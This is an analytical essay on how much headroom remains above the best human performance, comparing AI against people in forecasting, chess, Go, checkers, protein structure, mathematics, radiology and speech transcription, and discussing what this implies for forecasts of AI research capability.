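Older evidence from sport and film also suggests a low ceiling. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting markets with polls and simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. Its football model uses only the share of games that home teams win (58 percent) and each team's share of wins in its last 16 games. It estimates the home team's chance of winning as 0.58 plus half the difference between the two teams' shares. A home team that won 12 of its last 16 games, playing a visitor that won 8, gets 0.58 + (0.75 −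 0.50)/2, or about 70 percent.

The Las Vegas market missed the final margin by 13.3 points on average (root mean squared error), compared with 13.7 for the model, which was 3 percent worse, and 14.5 for a forecast based on home advantage alone. In baseball, the model and the market were equally accurate to two decimal places. For films, the market's error was 6 percent smaller than that of a model using only the number of cinema screens and web searches for the title. Goel and colleagues concluded that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

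Sports leagues try to keep games close, for example by capping team salaries, which could explain why the market had so little advantage over the model. Goel and colleagues therefore repeated the football comparison on the 37 percent of games in which a team with a winning record played one with a losing record. The market's predictions missed by 13.2 points and the model's by 13.5, so the advantage was still small.

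The study compared people with simple models but did not compare either with a perfect forecaster. Two methods that score alike may both be close to the limit, or they may both lack the same information. In football they are more likely to be close to the limit, because Nevada gamblers bet more than $1.1 billion on the sport in 2008 and anyone with a better method could have made a fortune. Alexander asked an AI coding agent to repeat the study with recent sports bets, and it reported almost the same result even though the volume of betting was far larger. He could not follow the agent's reasoning and does not vouch for it.

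Geopolitics may leave more room for judgement. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes the field as unfriendly to algorithms because the data are hard to quantify and comparable past cases are hard to identify. A simple model for a coup or a ceasefire has no input as useful as a team's last 16 results. Elections are an exception. Goel and colleagues cite work in which statistically corrected polls beat the best-known election market.

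### Three estimates of the limit

Alexander replied to the 2010 study in his August article by pointing out that in football the market improved on the model by 0.4 points, half as much as knowing the teams' records improved on knowing nothing about them (0.8 points). By that standard, the market's advantage is substantial. He also thinks that a 6 percent improvement for films is fairly good because the errors are on a logarithmic scale. In dollars, the improvement looks smaller. The market's error of 0.65 is a factor of 1.92, and the model's error of 0.69 is a factor of 1.99. For a $10 million forecast, the typical range is $5.2 million to $19.2 million for the market and $5.0 million to $19.9 million for the model.

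He also compared sports markets, which scored 0.04 Brier points better than always guessing 50 percent, with Metaculus's professionals, who mostly answer geopolitical questions and scored 0.13 better. This shows that the geopolitical questions were easier, but not that they leave more headroom. Alexander's example of an easy question is whether the United States will bomb Canada in the next month. If the true chance is 1 percent, a sensible forecaster beats the 50 percent guess by 0.24, but nobody can beat the sensible forecaster by more than 0.01.

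To estimate the limit, he used a scale similar to Elo on which the average person scores about 0, professional forecasters score 35 and a perfect score is 100. He then asked how far AI would go if its advance over people matched some earlier advance. He calls these comparisons anchors.

Under the markets anchor, the limit is 56 if AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models in the 2010 study. The team anchor uses Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters who have good tools and have consistently beaten ordinary superforecasters. If AI beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beat its predecessors, the limit is 65.

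For the chess anchor, Alexander estimates that an engine can give up 2.4 pawns and still be level with the best humans, and he rounds this up to three because the figure is still rising. Three pawns is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He therefore places the forecasting limit above the best people by three times the difference between Samotsvety and the professionals, which gives 85.

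To put these limits in more familiar terms, he considered an event that is going to happen but that a prediction market puts at 50 percent. He estimated the average probability that an AI at each limit would give it.

| Anchor | Limit on Alexander's scale | Average forecast for events that happen | Typical forecasts if well calibrated | Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models to markets | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
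| Professionals to the best team | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| Humans to chess engines | 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% | 0.19 |

Alexander does not give the figures in the last two columns, but they follow from his percentages. An AI does not know which events will happen, so it cannot raise its forecasts for only those events. At the lowest limit, it might forecast 64 percent on half of the questions and 36 percent on the rest, and be right about the odds each time. Its forecasts for the events that do happen then average 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or 54 percent. Moving from 50 to 64 percent is much more useful than the 54 percent average suggests.

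The gain of 0.02 at the lowest limit is as large as the superforecasters' lead over the best AI model on ForecastBench in October 2025. But it applies only to questions on which the market is undecided, and forecasters can gain less on the others. If Metaculus's professionals average a score of about 0.12, cutting their error by 3 to 6 percent, as in the 2010 study, would improve their overall score by only 0.007 to 0.014.

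All three limits are based on rough guesses. Alexander says he estimated some points on the scale with "napkin math" that relied increasingly on AI, and he does not show how he converted the limits into percentages. The scale is also logarithmic, so equal distances on it do not represent equal improvements.

The result depends most on Samotsvety's score. Its published track record suggests about 50, but Alexander describes that page as something of an advertisement, and a reviewer thought 40 more realistic. With a score of 50, the team anchor is 50 + 15 = 65. With 40, it is 40 + 5 = 45, which is below the markets anchor. The chess anchor varies even more because it adds three times as much to Samotsvety's score, giving 95 with a score of 50 and 55 with a score of 40. Alexander's 85 lies between them.

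The chess anchor also assumes that the best forecasters fall as far short of the limit as the best chess players do. Some readers of a draft objected that chess suits AI unusually well because a program can play itself millions of times. Alexander answered that this affects how easy it is to build a strong program, not how close the best humans are to optimal play. He is right about that, but how close the best humans come to the limit varies by field. An anchor based on checkers, where Tinsley was nearly perfect, would have put the limit just above the best people.

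Chess also differs from forecasting because a player can see everything that matters on the board, while much of what decides a war or an election is hidden from every forecaster. Engines can beat people despite a handicap partly by steering them into positions that people misplay, but a forecaster cannot make events harder for a rival to predict.

### What kind of error is left

The anchors borrow a number from some other advance. Another approach is to ask what kinds of error the best forecasters still make. Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed a model in 2021 that splits error into bias, noise and missing information, and *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) summarises it. If *θ* is the forecast and *T* is the truth, bias is the average of *θ* − *T*, and information is the covariance of *θ* and *T*, which measures how closely forecasts follow outcomes. Noise is the rest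 of the variation in the forecasts, var(*θ*) − cov(*θ*, *T*). (The notes subtract var(*T*) instead, which would count forecasts as free of noise whenever they varied as much as the outcomes, even if the two had nothing to do with each other.)

Averaging forecasts reduces noise but doesn't necessarily reduce bias or add information. Suppose ten forecasters each miss the true chance by about 10 percentage points in random directions. Their errors add 0.01 to each person's expected Brier score, but only 0.001 to the score of the group's average. If all ten are also 5 points too low, that bias adds another 0.0025 to both scores.

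ForecastBench scores the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, and Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals. Combining forecasts has probably removed most of the noise from both, so an AI that was only more consistent than a person would gain little against them. To do much better, it would need to be less biased or better informed.

Averaging also wastes information when people know different things. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) recommends removing bias from the forecasts, then using a model of how the forecasters' information differs to combine them. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two analysts each find an independent piece of evidence that raises its chance to 70 percent. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they make the odds 49 to 9, a chance of 84 percent. The average of the two forecasts is still 70 percent, which worsens the expected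 score by 0.02, as much as Alexander's lowest limit would improve it on an undecided question.

A single system that has read everything both analysts have read can make the combined forecast itself. When Alexander tried a commercial forecasting system in July, it cited 212 sources for one forecast, took five minutes and cost $8, according to Astral Codex Ten. Reading this widely is probably AI's best way to outperform human teams, but only where the relevant facts are public and scattered.

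Training can also help a model use evidence better. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a language model rewarded under different scoring rules, and analyzes their gains with the bias-information-noise model. The version rewarded with the Brier score improved mainly in information, with little change in noise. A rule labeled Beta(2,8) reduced bias the most, and two other rules made the forecasts noisier. These gains are measured against the same model before training, so the model could just be catching up with good human forecasters.

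Betting profits are limited evidence that an AI forecasts better than the best humans. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, so some prices there had been wrong. But a person needs hours to find and study a mispriced market, while an AI can bet on hundreds a week. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because his system had already taken the easiest profits. Much of the money may have come from markets that no skilled person had examined, and those profits would show little about how the AI would do on questions that skilled people study closely.

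### What would settle it by 2028

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, calls Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion baseless and "already being falsified". On forecasting, it points out that AI had passed the median member of the public and was about a year of progress behind superforecasters. Neither fact contradicts a prediction about trained humans, and neither does parity with superforecasters, which came sooner than the essay expected. The essay's better argument is that the earlier plateau in protein structure prediction turned out to be far below the limit. This shows that a plateau can be misleading, but it doesn't show that the plateau in human forecasting is.

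The benchmarks also cover more than geopolitics. Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench's market questions have included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. An AI could lead on such questions by looking things up quickly and still have no advantage in predicting a war.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not define "meaningfully", but a lead of 0.017 Brier points is a reasonable threshold. Superforecasters led AI by that much in an earlier comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, and the institute equated the gap with about a year of AI progress. Observers treated this as a real lead when humans held it, so a lead of the same size for AI should count too.

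Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear by mid-2027 and decisive by mid-2028. His July estimate put the best AI systems at 31 points on the Metaculus scale, improving by 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would reach about 53 in two years, above his range of 40 to 50 for the best human team under ideal conditions. They would reach 56, the lowest of his three limits, in late 2028, and 85 in 2031. A result in mid-2028 could therefore show that AI had passed the best people without showing which limit was right.

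A single season of contests is too small to detect a lead of this size. On undecided questions, the forecasts in the table would beat a 50 percent forecast by about 4, 6 and 13 points on Metaculus's head-to-head score. The margin of error for summer 2026 was about 6 points either way. Pooling six seasons of that size, or about two years of contests, would reduce the margin to about 2.5 points. A 4-point lead would then usually be detectable, but the lead over all questions would be smaller because many are not close.

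The comparison also depends on which tools the humans may use. Narayanan and Kapoor allow the human team simple automated tools, and top forecasters already use AI for research. *AI is not normal technology* objects that if the human side may use any AI, every improvement in AI helps both sides and the prediction can never fail. In chess, Kasparov argued for years that a human and an engine together were stronger than an engine alone, but by about 2013, according to the essay, the human partner had become useless. The equivalent test in forecasting would be whether a human team with access to the best AI forecaster can still improve on the AI's forecasts.

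Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better case in 2028 if professional teams with ordinary software stayed within a point or two of the best AI over several hundred new geopolitical questions, while AI kept improving at other tasks. Alexander would have the better case if AI led by 4 points or more on the same questions and the lead was still growing. A small, steady lead would leave them disagreeing about how large a lead matters. Goel and colleagues doubted that differences of a few percentage points matter for most political or business decisions, but Alexander would be excited by a gain of 4.

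Contests like these can only compare forecasters with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute is also working with Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, to test whether AI can forecast the effects of a decision, as Alexander reported in November. The game suits this test because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. Replaying the same position many times would also show the true chance of each outcome, and therefore the irreducible error. Researchers could then measure how far people and AI are from that limit, at least for events in the game.

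## Was the size of the gap predictable?

The best advance estimates of the gap were in protein structure prediction and Go. Chess forecasters did worse, and in several other cases nobody made an estimate. None of the good estimates were based on how long the human plateau had lasted.

| Case | Human record before machines | What people predicted | Method | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Tinsley lost fewer than one game in 200 over four decades | Perfect play leads to a draw | Published analysis | Proved in 2007, with Tinsley perhaps 10 to 50 Elo points short of perfect |
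| Two bishops against a knight | Same verdict from 1851 to 1983 | The defender can hold the key position | Earlier books | The bishops win |
| Chess | Top rating rose 97 points in 42 years | A machine 500 points above Kasparov's record, perhaps by 1992 | Straight line through ratings and search depth | Narrow win in 1997, lead of 700 points or more by 2026 |
| Go | Move quality flat from 1950 to 2016 | Perfect play about three or four stones away, and no machine win for at least a decade | Players' and specialists' judgement | Machine win in 2016, competitive match at two stones in 2026 |
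| Protein structure, hardest targets | Nearly random for about ten years | Average score of about 85 by 2022 | Trend over recent contests | About 85 in 2020 |
| Unit distances | Growth rate unimproved since 1946 | No better rate exists | Erdős's conjecture | Exponent raised by at least 0.014 in 2026 |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | Upper bound fell by 0.0005 from 2023 to 2025 | The exponent is 2 | Widely shared belief | It is 2.25 |
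| Forecasting | No long record | AI level with superforecasters in November 2026 | Straight line through benchmark scores | Roughly level by July 2026, no clear lead |

### Whether, when and by how much

Experts who doubted that machines could beat the best players were wrong in chess and Go. Optimists did little better, because they often got the date wrong. In 1968 the international master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, blames overconfidence for the consecutive bets that leading computer scientists lost to Levy. The program Chess 4.7 scored only a point and a half against him in 1978. Eleven years later, Deep Thought beat him 4–0, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*.

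Some of the predicted dates in the table were too early and others too late. Deep Thought's developers predicted a date five years too early. Go specialists expected to wait at least another decade but waited only months, and AlQuraishi's date for proteins was two years too late. Since 2016, the wrong dates in these fields have mostly been too late.

A forecast of the gap means little without a date or a particular machine. Deep Blue's 1997 result put it about 60 points above Kasparov. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* lists the best engine at 3558 by July 2020, 676 points above Carlsen's peak. That lead is rough because engine and human ratings come from different pools, but it must have passed 500 between 1997 and 2020. The 1990 forecast of 500 was therefore much too high for the machine it described and too low for later ones.

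### Ranking the predictors

The table ranks six predictors by how much they would have helped someone estimate headroom in advance.

| Predictor | Would machines pass humans? | When? | By how much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known or bounded ceiling | Only rules it out when there is no room | No help | Best, but as a maximum |
| Experts' estimates of their distance from perfection | Little help | No help | Good in Go and checkers, poor in rare endgames and mathematics |
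| Extrapolated machine progress | Some help | Best | Good for a specified machine, not for the final gap |
| Human improvement after better examples | Too late | Too late | Shows afterwards how much was convention |
| Spread between the best and the merely good | No help | No help | No help |
| Length of the plateau | No help | No help | Almost no help |

Protein structure prediction is the strongest evidence that a known limit can predict the size of the gap. The limit set by laboratory error left programs roughly 50 points to gain on the hardest targets after 2016, and AlphaFold 2 gained about 45. For 3×3 matrices with integer coefficients, the proved lower bound on multiplications equals the record, so the correct forecast is no gap. Most proved bounds are looser; the one for 4×4 matrices left room to save 33 multiplications, and AI has saved one.

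Experts judged their distance from perfection well when they regularly discovered their own mistakes. Go professionals reviewed every game, and their estimate that they were three or four stones from perfect play still looks reasonable. Checkers players argued over the same openings for a century and correctly concluded that perfect play leads to a draw. Chess books were wrong about two bishops against a knight, and nobody corrected them because hardly anyone played the ending out. Mathematicians had no feedback on their conjectures either, and they erred in both directions. Most thought Erdős's growth rate could not rise, and many thought the matrix exponent would fall all the way to 2. The experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, and it is more useful to ask how they would have discovered a mistake.

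Extrapolating machine progress was the only method that gave usable dates, but the results depended heavily on the assumed rate. Three groups made projections from machines of about 1990. Hsu and colleagues assumed a gain of 200 rating points for each extra half-move of search, or about 77 points per doubling of speed, and projected a rating of 3400. Hans Berliner's group, which had built the rival machine Hitech, ran extensive matches between versions of a program and, according to Regan, concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce world-championship play in the foreseeable future. Robinson used Ken Thompson's experiments to assume only 40 points per doubling above 2500, and expected a rating near 3000 from a machine that searched 3.75 billion positions per second.

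Regan places Deep Blue between the first two projections. Robinson's rate fits Deep Blue best. The machine was 267 times as fast as Deep Thought, or about eight doublings, which adds about 320 points to a starting rating of 2600 and gives 2920. Kasparov was rated about 2795 in 1997, so the match implies a rating of about 2850 for Deep Blue on the international scale. Regan's rating of the machine's moves is also 2850. The straight-line rule gives 3220. Six games are too few to tell 2920 from 2850, but they are evidence against 3220. None of these projections accounted for how much software would improve. In a 2014 experiment that Regan cites, a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster.

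Trends in playing strength also gave a better warning in Go than trends in computing speed. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, written before Go programs had passed the best players, shows a 2013 chart of the programs' progress and describes them as "getting close". Go specialists at the time still expected it would take a decade or more for programs to win. But mathematical records offered no useful trend to extend. The unit distance bound had not moved in decades, and the matrix exponent had been falling in steps too small to suggest a jump to 2.25.

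How much people improve after seeing better examples mainly helps explain a gap. Go professionals removed nearly a third of their opening errors, so much of that gap came from convention, whereas neural-network engines barely changed elite chess. Mathematicians extended AI's results on unit distances and elliptic curves within weeks or months. People can also get worse. In a 2025 Polish observational study, doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Go players studied why the program's moves worked, while a doctor can follow a highlighted spot on the screen without learning from it.

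A comparison of checkers and chess suggests that the gap between the best player and other strong players doesn't predict how much headroom remains. Against Chinook, Tinsley scored 35 points out of 67 and Ron King scored 4½ out of 16, which puts Tinsley about 180 Elo points ahead, although Chinook changed between those games. Carlsen at his peak was also about 180 points ahead of a grandmaster rated 2700. But Tinsley had perhaps 10 to 50 points of headroom, while Carlsen had at least 600, based on Regan's range for perfect play.

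### Whether plateau length carries any information

Across these cases there is no visible relation between the length of a plateau and the headroom above it. Go ranks near the top by length, with 66 flat years, and protein structure ranks last, with about ten, yet protein structure had most of its scoring scale still open. The record for 3×3 matrices lasted fifty years and had no headroom at all, while the matrix exponent fell by 0.12 after decades of tiny gains.

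The length of a plateau may still be some evidence that a field is near its ceiling. Suppose a forecaster thinks a field is equally likely to be near its ceiling or far below it. A field near its ceiling will certainly stay flat, but a field far below it stays flat only until someone finds a better method. If the chance of finding one is 20 percent per decade, a field far below its ceiling has a 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, chance of staying flat for five decades. After five flat decades, the forecaster should therefore raise the probability that the field is near its ceiling from 50 to 75 percent.

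Now suppose everyone works with the same method, so that the chance of finding a better one is only 2 percent per decade. The probability of five decades without improvement is then 90 percent, and the forecaster's estimate rises only from 50 to 53 percent.

A plateau's length therefore matters only to the extent that people tried different approaches during it. People put plenty of effort into Go but tried few different approaches, and the same was true of the unit distance problem, where most experts were trying to prove the conjecture. Almost nobody had searched for kissing arrangements between dimensions 48 and 64, so the age of those records was uninformative. The length of the protein plateau mostly reflected how long the sequence data took to arrive.

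A long plateau is less useful for predicting the size of the gap than for predicting that people will keep performing at about the same level until something arrives from outside, such as new data, a machine or a new technique.

### Comparing Elo points, stones and multiplications

The gap is about 700 Elo points in chess, two or three stones in Go, roughly 50 GDT points for the hardest proteins and one multiplication for 4×4 matrices. Comparing the sizes of these gaps requires a common unit.

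Handicaps come closest to a common measure of the gap for the two board games, but there is no way to convert a knight in chess into two stones in Go. Winning percentages can be converted into Elo points in any game, but those points aren't comparable across games either, because they depend on how long the game lasts.

Suppose each move adds a small edge for the better player plus some luck. Over a game, the edge grows in proportion to the number of moves, but the luck grows only with the square root of that number. A player who scores 76 percent (a lead of 200 Elo points) would score about 92 percent (a lead of about 430 points) in a game four times as long, without making better decisions. Regan points out that each Go player makes over a hundred moves and that the margin between winning and losing is tiny, so the Elo ceiling may be further away in Go than in chess.

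Another option is to express each gap as a share of the headroom. AlphaFold 2 closed about 90 percent of the headroom on the hardest proteins, and AI has closed at least 3 percent of it for 4×4 matrices. The calculation fails for chess. Regan's range for perfect play is 3500 to 4000, so an engine rated 3612 has closed anywhere from 65 percent of Carlsen's headroom to more than all of it. The upper figure is impossible because the calculation mixes rating scales that nobody has calibrated against each other.

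Ordinary AI benchmarks have the same problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares human and AI scores on six tests, including medical diagnosis and household robotics, and warns that the scores cannot be compared across tests. For two of the tests, the human score is simply set at 100 because people do such tasks routinely.

A scale of ordered levels needs no units. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* calls a machine superhuman when it always wins, as chess programs did by 2006, and efficient when human advice no longer improves its results, which happened in chess around 2016. We can ask in any field whether human advice still helps. Machines are probably efficient at modelling single proteins, because an automatic server produced the best models in 2024. They are not efficient at finding high-rank elliptic curves, since Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li went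 past Claude's rank 31 with ideas of their own. Forecasting programs are at most level with people, and nobody has measured whether a strong human team still improves on them. The scale puts the fields in a sensible order but doesn't measure the size of any gap.

### Fields where machines have not pulled away

Most of these cases are well known because machines won clearly, and performance in games is unusually easy to measure. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that machines took about 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman at chess and over 30 years at Go, but only three years to go from untrained to trained human level at classifying images. It found few other fields with records good enough for such estimates.

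Memory is another source of bias. *"Superhuman" isn't well specified* describes an initial list of clear machine wins that included the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. The StarCraft result turned out to be a false memory and the Dota 2 result doubtful, although OpenAI's program had beaten a top professional team.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites superhuman performance in several tasks as a proof of concept that human ability does not cap AI. These wins are enough to prove that AI can surpass humans at some tasks, but not to estimate how common such tasks are. Less famous fields matter more for that estimate.

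#### Radiology

Radiologists' error rates have looked flat for longer than almost any record in the opening table. Brady's *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) lists studies going back to 1949, when observers disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of chest X-rays for suspected tuberculosis. It puts the everyday error rate at 3 to 5 percent and describes discrepancy rates as apparently constant over sixty years. *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes* reports an average error rate of about 30 percent on test sets of images with proven disease, unchanged since researchers first estimated it in the 1960s.

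The measure in these studies changed as X-rays gave way to CT and MRI, and a constant error rate on harder images might hide a good deal of improvement. The standard of truth is also weak. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* explains that expert opinion usually defines what counts as an error, so if a machine finds a tumour that a panel of radiologists missed, its correct finding is scored as a mistake.

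Later events sometimes show who was right, and they suggest headroom. In a 1993 study that Brady lists, radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of women whose breast cancer had since been found. They saw signs of cancer in 41 percent of cases when reading blind and in 75 percent when they knew the outcome. Hindsight inflates the second figure, but the first shows that the images often contained information the original readers had missed.

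In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The best evidence that this was too early comes from Radiology's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., September 2025) found that radiologists diagnosed 83 percent of cases correctly, while the best model managed about 30 percent. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51 percent, ahead of trainees at 45 percent.

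The 2026 version of the test has 200 cases and asks for a confidence rating with each answer. A confident correct diagnosis earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder. The leading model was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, and most of the remaining gap came from it answering when it should have said "I don't know."

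The test covers general-purpose models, but developers also build specialised ones. Hall's *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (2026) reports a prostate cancer system that ranks a scan with cancer above one without it 89 percent of the time. In September 2026, 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* described a model published in *Science* as the first expert-level general imaging AI, but said that AI had still not conquered radiology. Radiology may not remain a counter-example for long.

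#### Speech transcription

Transcribing speech is an ordinary skill, and there is little reason to think people have become better at it in recent decades, though nobody has tracked it on a fixed test. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. The best speech recognition systems had error rates of 20 to 30 percent in 2005. They now have error rates of about 2 percent on read speech and 5 to 12 percent on spontaneous speech, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026).

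Researchers first claimed parity with human transcribers on conversational speech in 2017. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) gives their system's error rates on two sets of telephone calls as 5.8 and 11 percent, against 5.9 and 11.3 percent for humans. Nine years later, machines have not pulled far ahead. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports an error rate of 5.14 percent for its automatic transcripts of American radio, measured against human transcripts. Two people who transcribed the same 100 clips differed by 2.57 percent.

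The researchers call the difference modest, but it is probably larger than it looks, because the 2.57 percent includes errors by both transcribers. If they are equally accurate and seldom make the same mistake, each gets about 1.3 percent of words wrong. Subtracting the reference transcriber's 1.3 percent from the machine's 5.14 percent leaves about 3.9 percent, three times the human rate.

By the same arithmetic, a perfect machine could beat these transcribers by only about 1.3 percentage points. The limit is less certain for a mumbled phone call, because the only correct transcript is the one human listeners agree on.

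#### What the counter-examples change

With these two fields in the table, the gap ranges from slightly negative to very large, and fields with flat human records appear at both ends. This makes the length of the plateau look even less useful as a predictor. Hinton's forecast is also an exception to the recent pattern of predictions that set the date too late.

Radiology and speech transcription also differ from chess in that human judgement often supplies the correct answer, which limits how far ahead a machine can appear to be. A chess win, a structure measured in a laboratory or a proof can be confirmed without an expert's opinion. This difference may help to explain where large gaps appear, but forecasting does not fit it well. Events decide which forecasts were right, yet AI has so far only drawn level with people.

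A counter-example can also stop being one. Chess would have been on this list in 1990, and the best model's accuracy on radiology cases rose from about 30 percent to near the human level in roughly a year, although the two versions of the test differ.

### How few cases there are

The eight rows of the opening table fairly count as four independent cases, or six on a generous count. Checkers, chess and the endgame databases share search methods. Google DeepMind built both AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and Leela Chess Zero grew out of a Go program that imitated AlphaGo's approach. Language models produced most of the recent results in both mathematics and forecasting, so one advance could have moved both fields.

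Suppose machines had clearly passed the best humans in all four of four fields picked at random. That result would still occur one time in twenty if machines had passed them in only 47 percent of all fields. For six out of six, the figure is 61 percent. Nobody picked these fields at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The ranking of predictors is just as vulnerable to chance. A worthless predictor that is right half the time has a one in sixteen chance of being right in all four cases. With six such predictors, the chance that at least one is right in all four is about one in three. The middle of the ranking could easily change with the next field that machines enter. The top and bottom are safer because they don't depend only on counting cases. A proved bound limits headroom regardless of results in other fields, and a long plateau is weak evidence wherever everyone has been trying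 the same thing.

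## What this means for forecasts of AI capability

Forecasters of general AI ask how long a system will take to go from an ordinary person's ability to the best person's, and how much further it can go. Board games provide long records of both, but it is unclear how well those records apply to other skills.

### Crossing the human range

In chess, AI Impacts counts about 49 years from beginner to superhuman play. The count starts with a 1957 program that the roboticist Hans Moravec rated at about 800, though he gave no source. It ends in 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902 and passed the human record of 2851. Engines then improved for at least 14 more years, to 3558 in July 2020. (AI Impacts' summary gives about 11 years, but the dates it lists are 14 years apart.) They are still improving in 2026, 20 years after passing the human record.

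Taken at face value, these ratings rose by 43 points a year before machines passed the best human and by 47 points a year from then until 2020. The early ratings are unreliable and the rating pools differ, so the two rates may not be so close. Still, the record shows no sign that engines' improvement slowed when they reached the human champion's level.

AI also took decades to cross the range of human skill in other games. A 1952 checkers program could challenge a respectable amateur, and Chinook reached world-class play about forty years later. Backgammon took roughly twenty years. On *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson took only two or three years to go from matching weaker champions to beating the best, but AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade.

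Language models have improved faster than chess programs did. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge on which random guessing scores 25 percent. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 had scored 86.4 percent by 2023. Moving quickly through the human range does not prove that the range is narrow, because developers may have increased computing power and spending much faster than chess programmers did.

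### Is the human range narrow or wide?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the "village idiot" and Einstein are very close together on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and possible superintelligences. Human brains are nearly identical in design, so getting an AI from one person's level to the other's should take little engineering. If he is right, AI will pass through the human range quickly, and a forecaster who waits for it to reach average human ability will get little warning before it surpasses the best humans.

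Katja Grace of AI Impacts cited the long time AI took to cross the human range in games as evidence that the range is wide. AI Impacts also points to large differences between people. In a 1957 study of research laboratories, the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners, despite having the same basic body design.

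AI Impacts concludes that we can infer rather little from differences between people about how hard it is to build a better mind. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that does not mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in ability whether improving the brain was easy or hard.

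Grace also explained why general AI might cross the range faster than game programs did. In AI Impacts' 2015 essay, she estimated that doubling a chess program's hardware adds 30 to 60 Elo points, while doubling the size of a human brain would add very roughly 300. At those rates, a chess program needs 33 to 67 doublings to climb the 2,000 points from beginner to world champion, but a system that scaled like a brain would need about seven. Her figure for brains is a long extrapolation, because it relies on the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence among living people, whose brains differ by much less than a factor of two.

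Neither view of the human range settles how much headroom there is above it. Programs took decades to cross the human range in both checkers and chess, but the ceiling in checkers was just above Marion Tinsley's level, while chess had room for several hundred Elo points above the best humans.

### Research skill in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes a model of how quickly AI could automate AI research. One of its milestones is the superhuman AI researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026 they all forecast that AI would probably reach this point in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development.

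What happens after that milestone depends heavily on headroom. The model includes a quantity called research taste, which is the skill of choosing experiments that are worth running. It treats taste as an exponential function of a researcher's distance from the median:

taste = 3.7^(*s*/3)

Here *s* is the number of standard deviations a researcher is above the median researcher, whose taste is 1. A researcher three standard deviations above the median, roughly the best at a large company, has a taste of 3.7. The model also defines a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. That puts it nine standard deviations above the median, where the formula gives a taste of about 51.

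No human researcher has ever been nine standard deviations above the median, so nobody can check the formula there. The result is very sensitive to where the ceiling is.

| Where research taste stops improving | Taste compared with the median researcher | Taste compared with the best researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 standard deviations | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| 6 standard deviations | 13.7 | 3.7 |
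| 9 standard deviations | 50.7 | 13.7 |

The 3.7 figure describes differences among people, so a survey of researchers could in principle support it, but no survey can show that the same curve continues beyond the best researchers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that only some of its parameter values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

Game data can show that a machine can lead the best human by twice the best human's lead over other experts, but not that this is possible in research. If a typical grandmaster is rated 2500, Carlsen's peak of 2882 was 382 points higher. A machine with twice that lead over Carlsen would be rated 3646, close to the 3612 that one testing group gives Stockfish 18. In checkers, such a lead is probably impossible. Tinsley was about 180 points better than Ron King, so a machine would have to be 360 points better than Tinsley,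 but perfect play is probably only 10 to 50 points above him.

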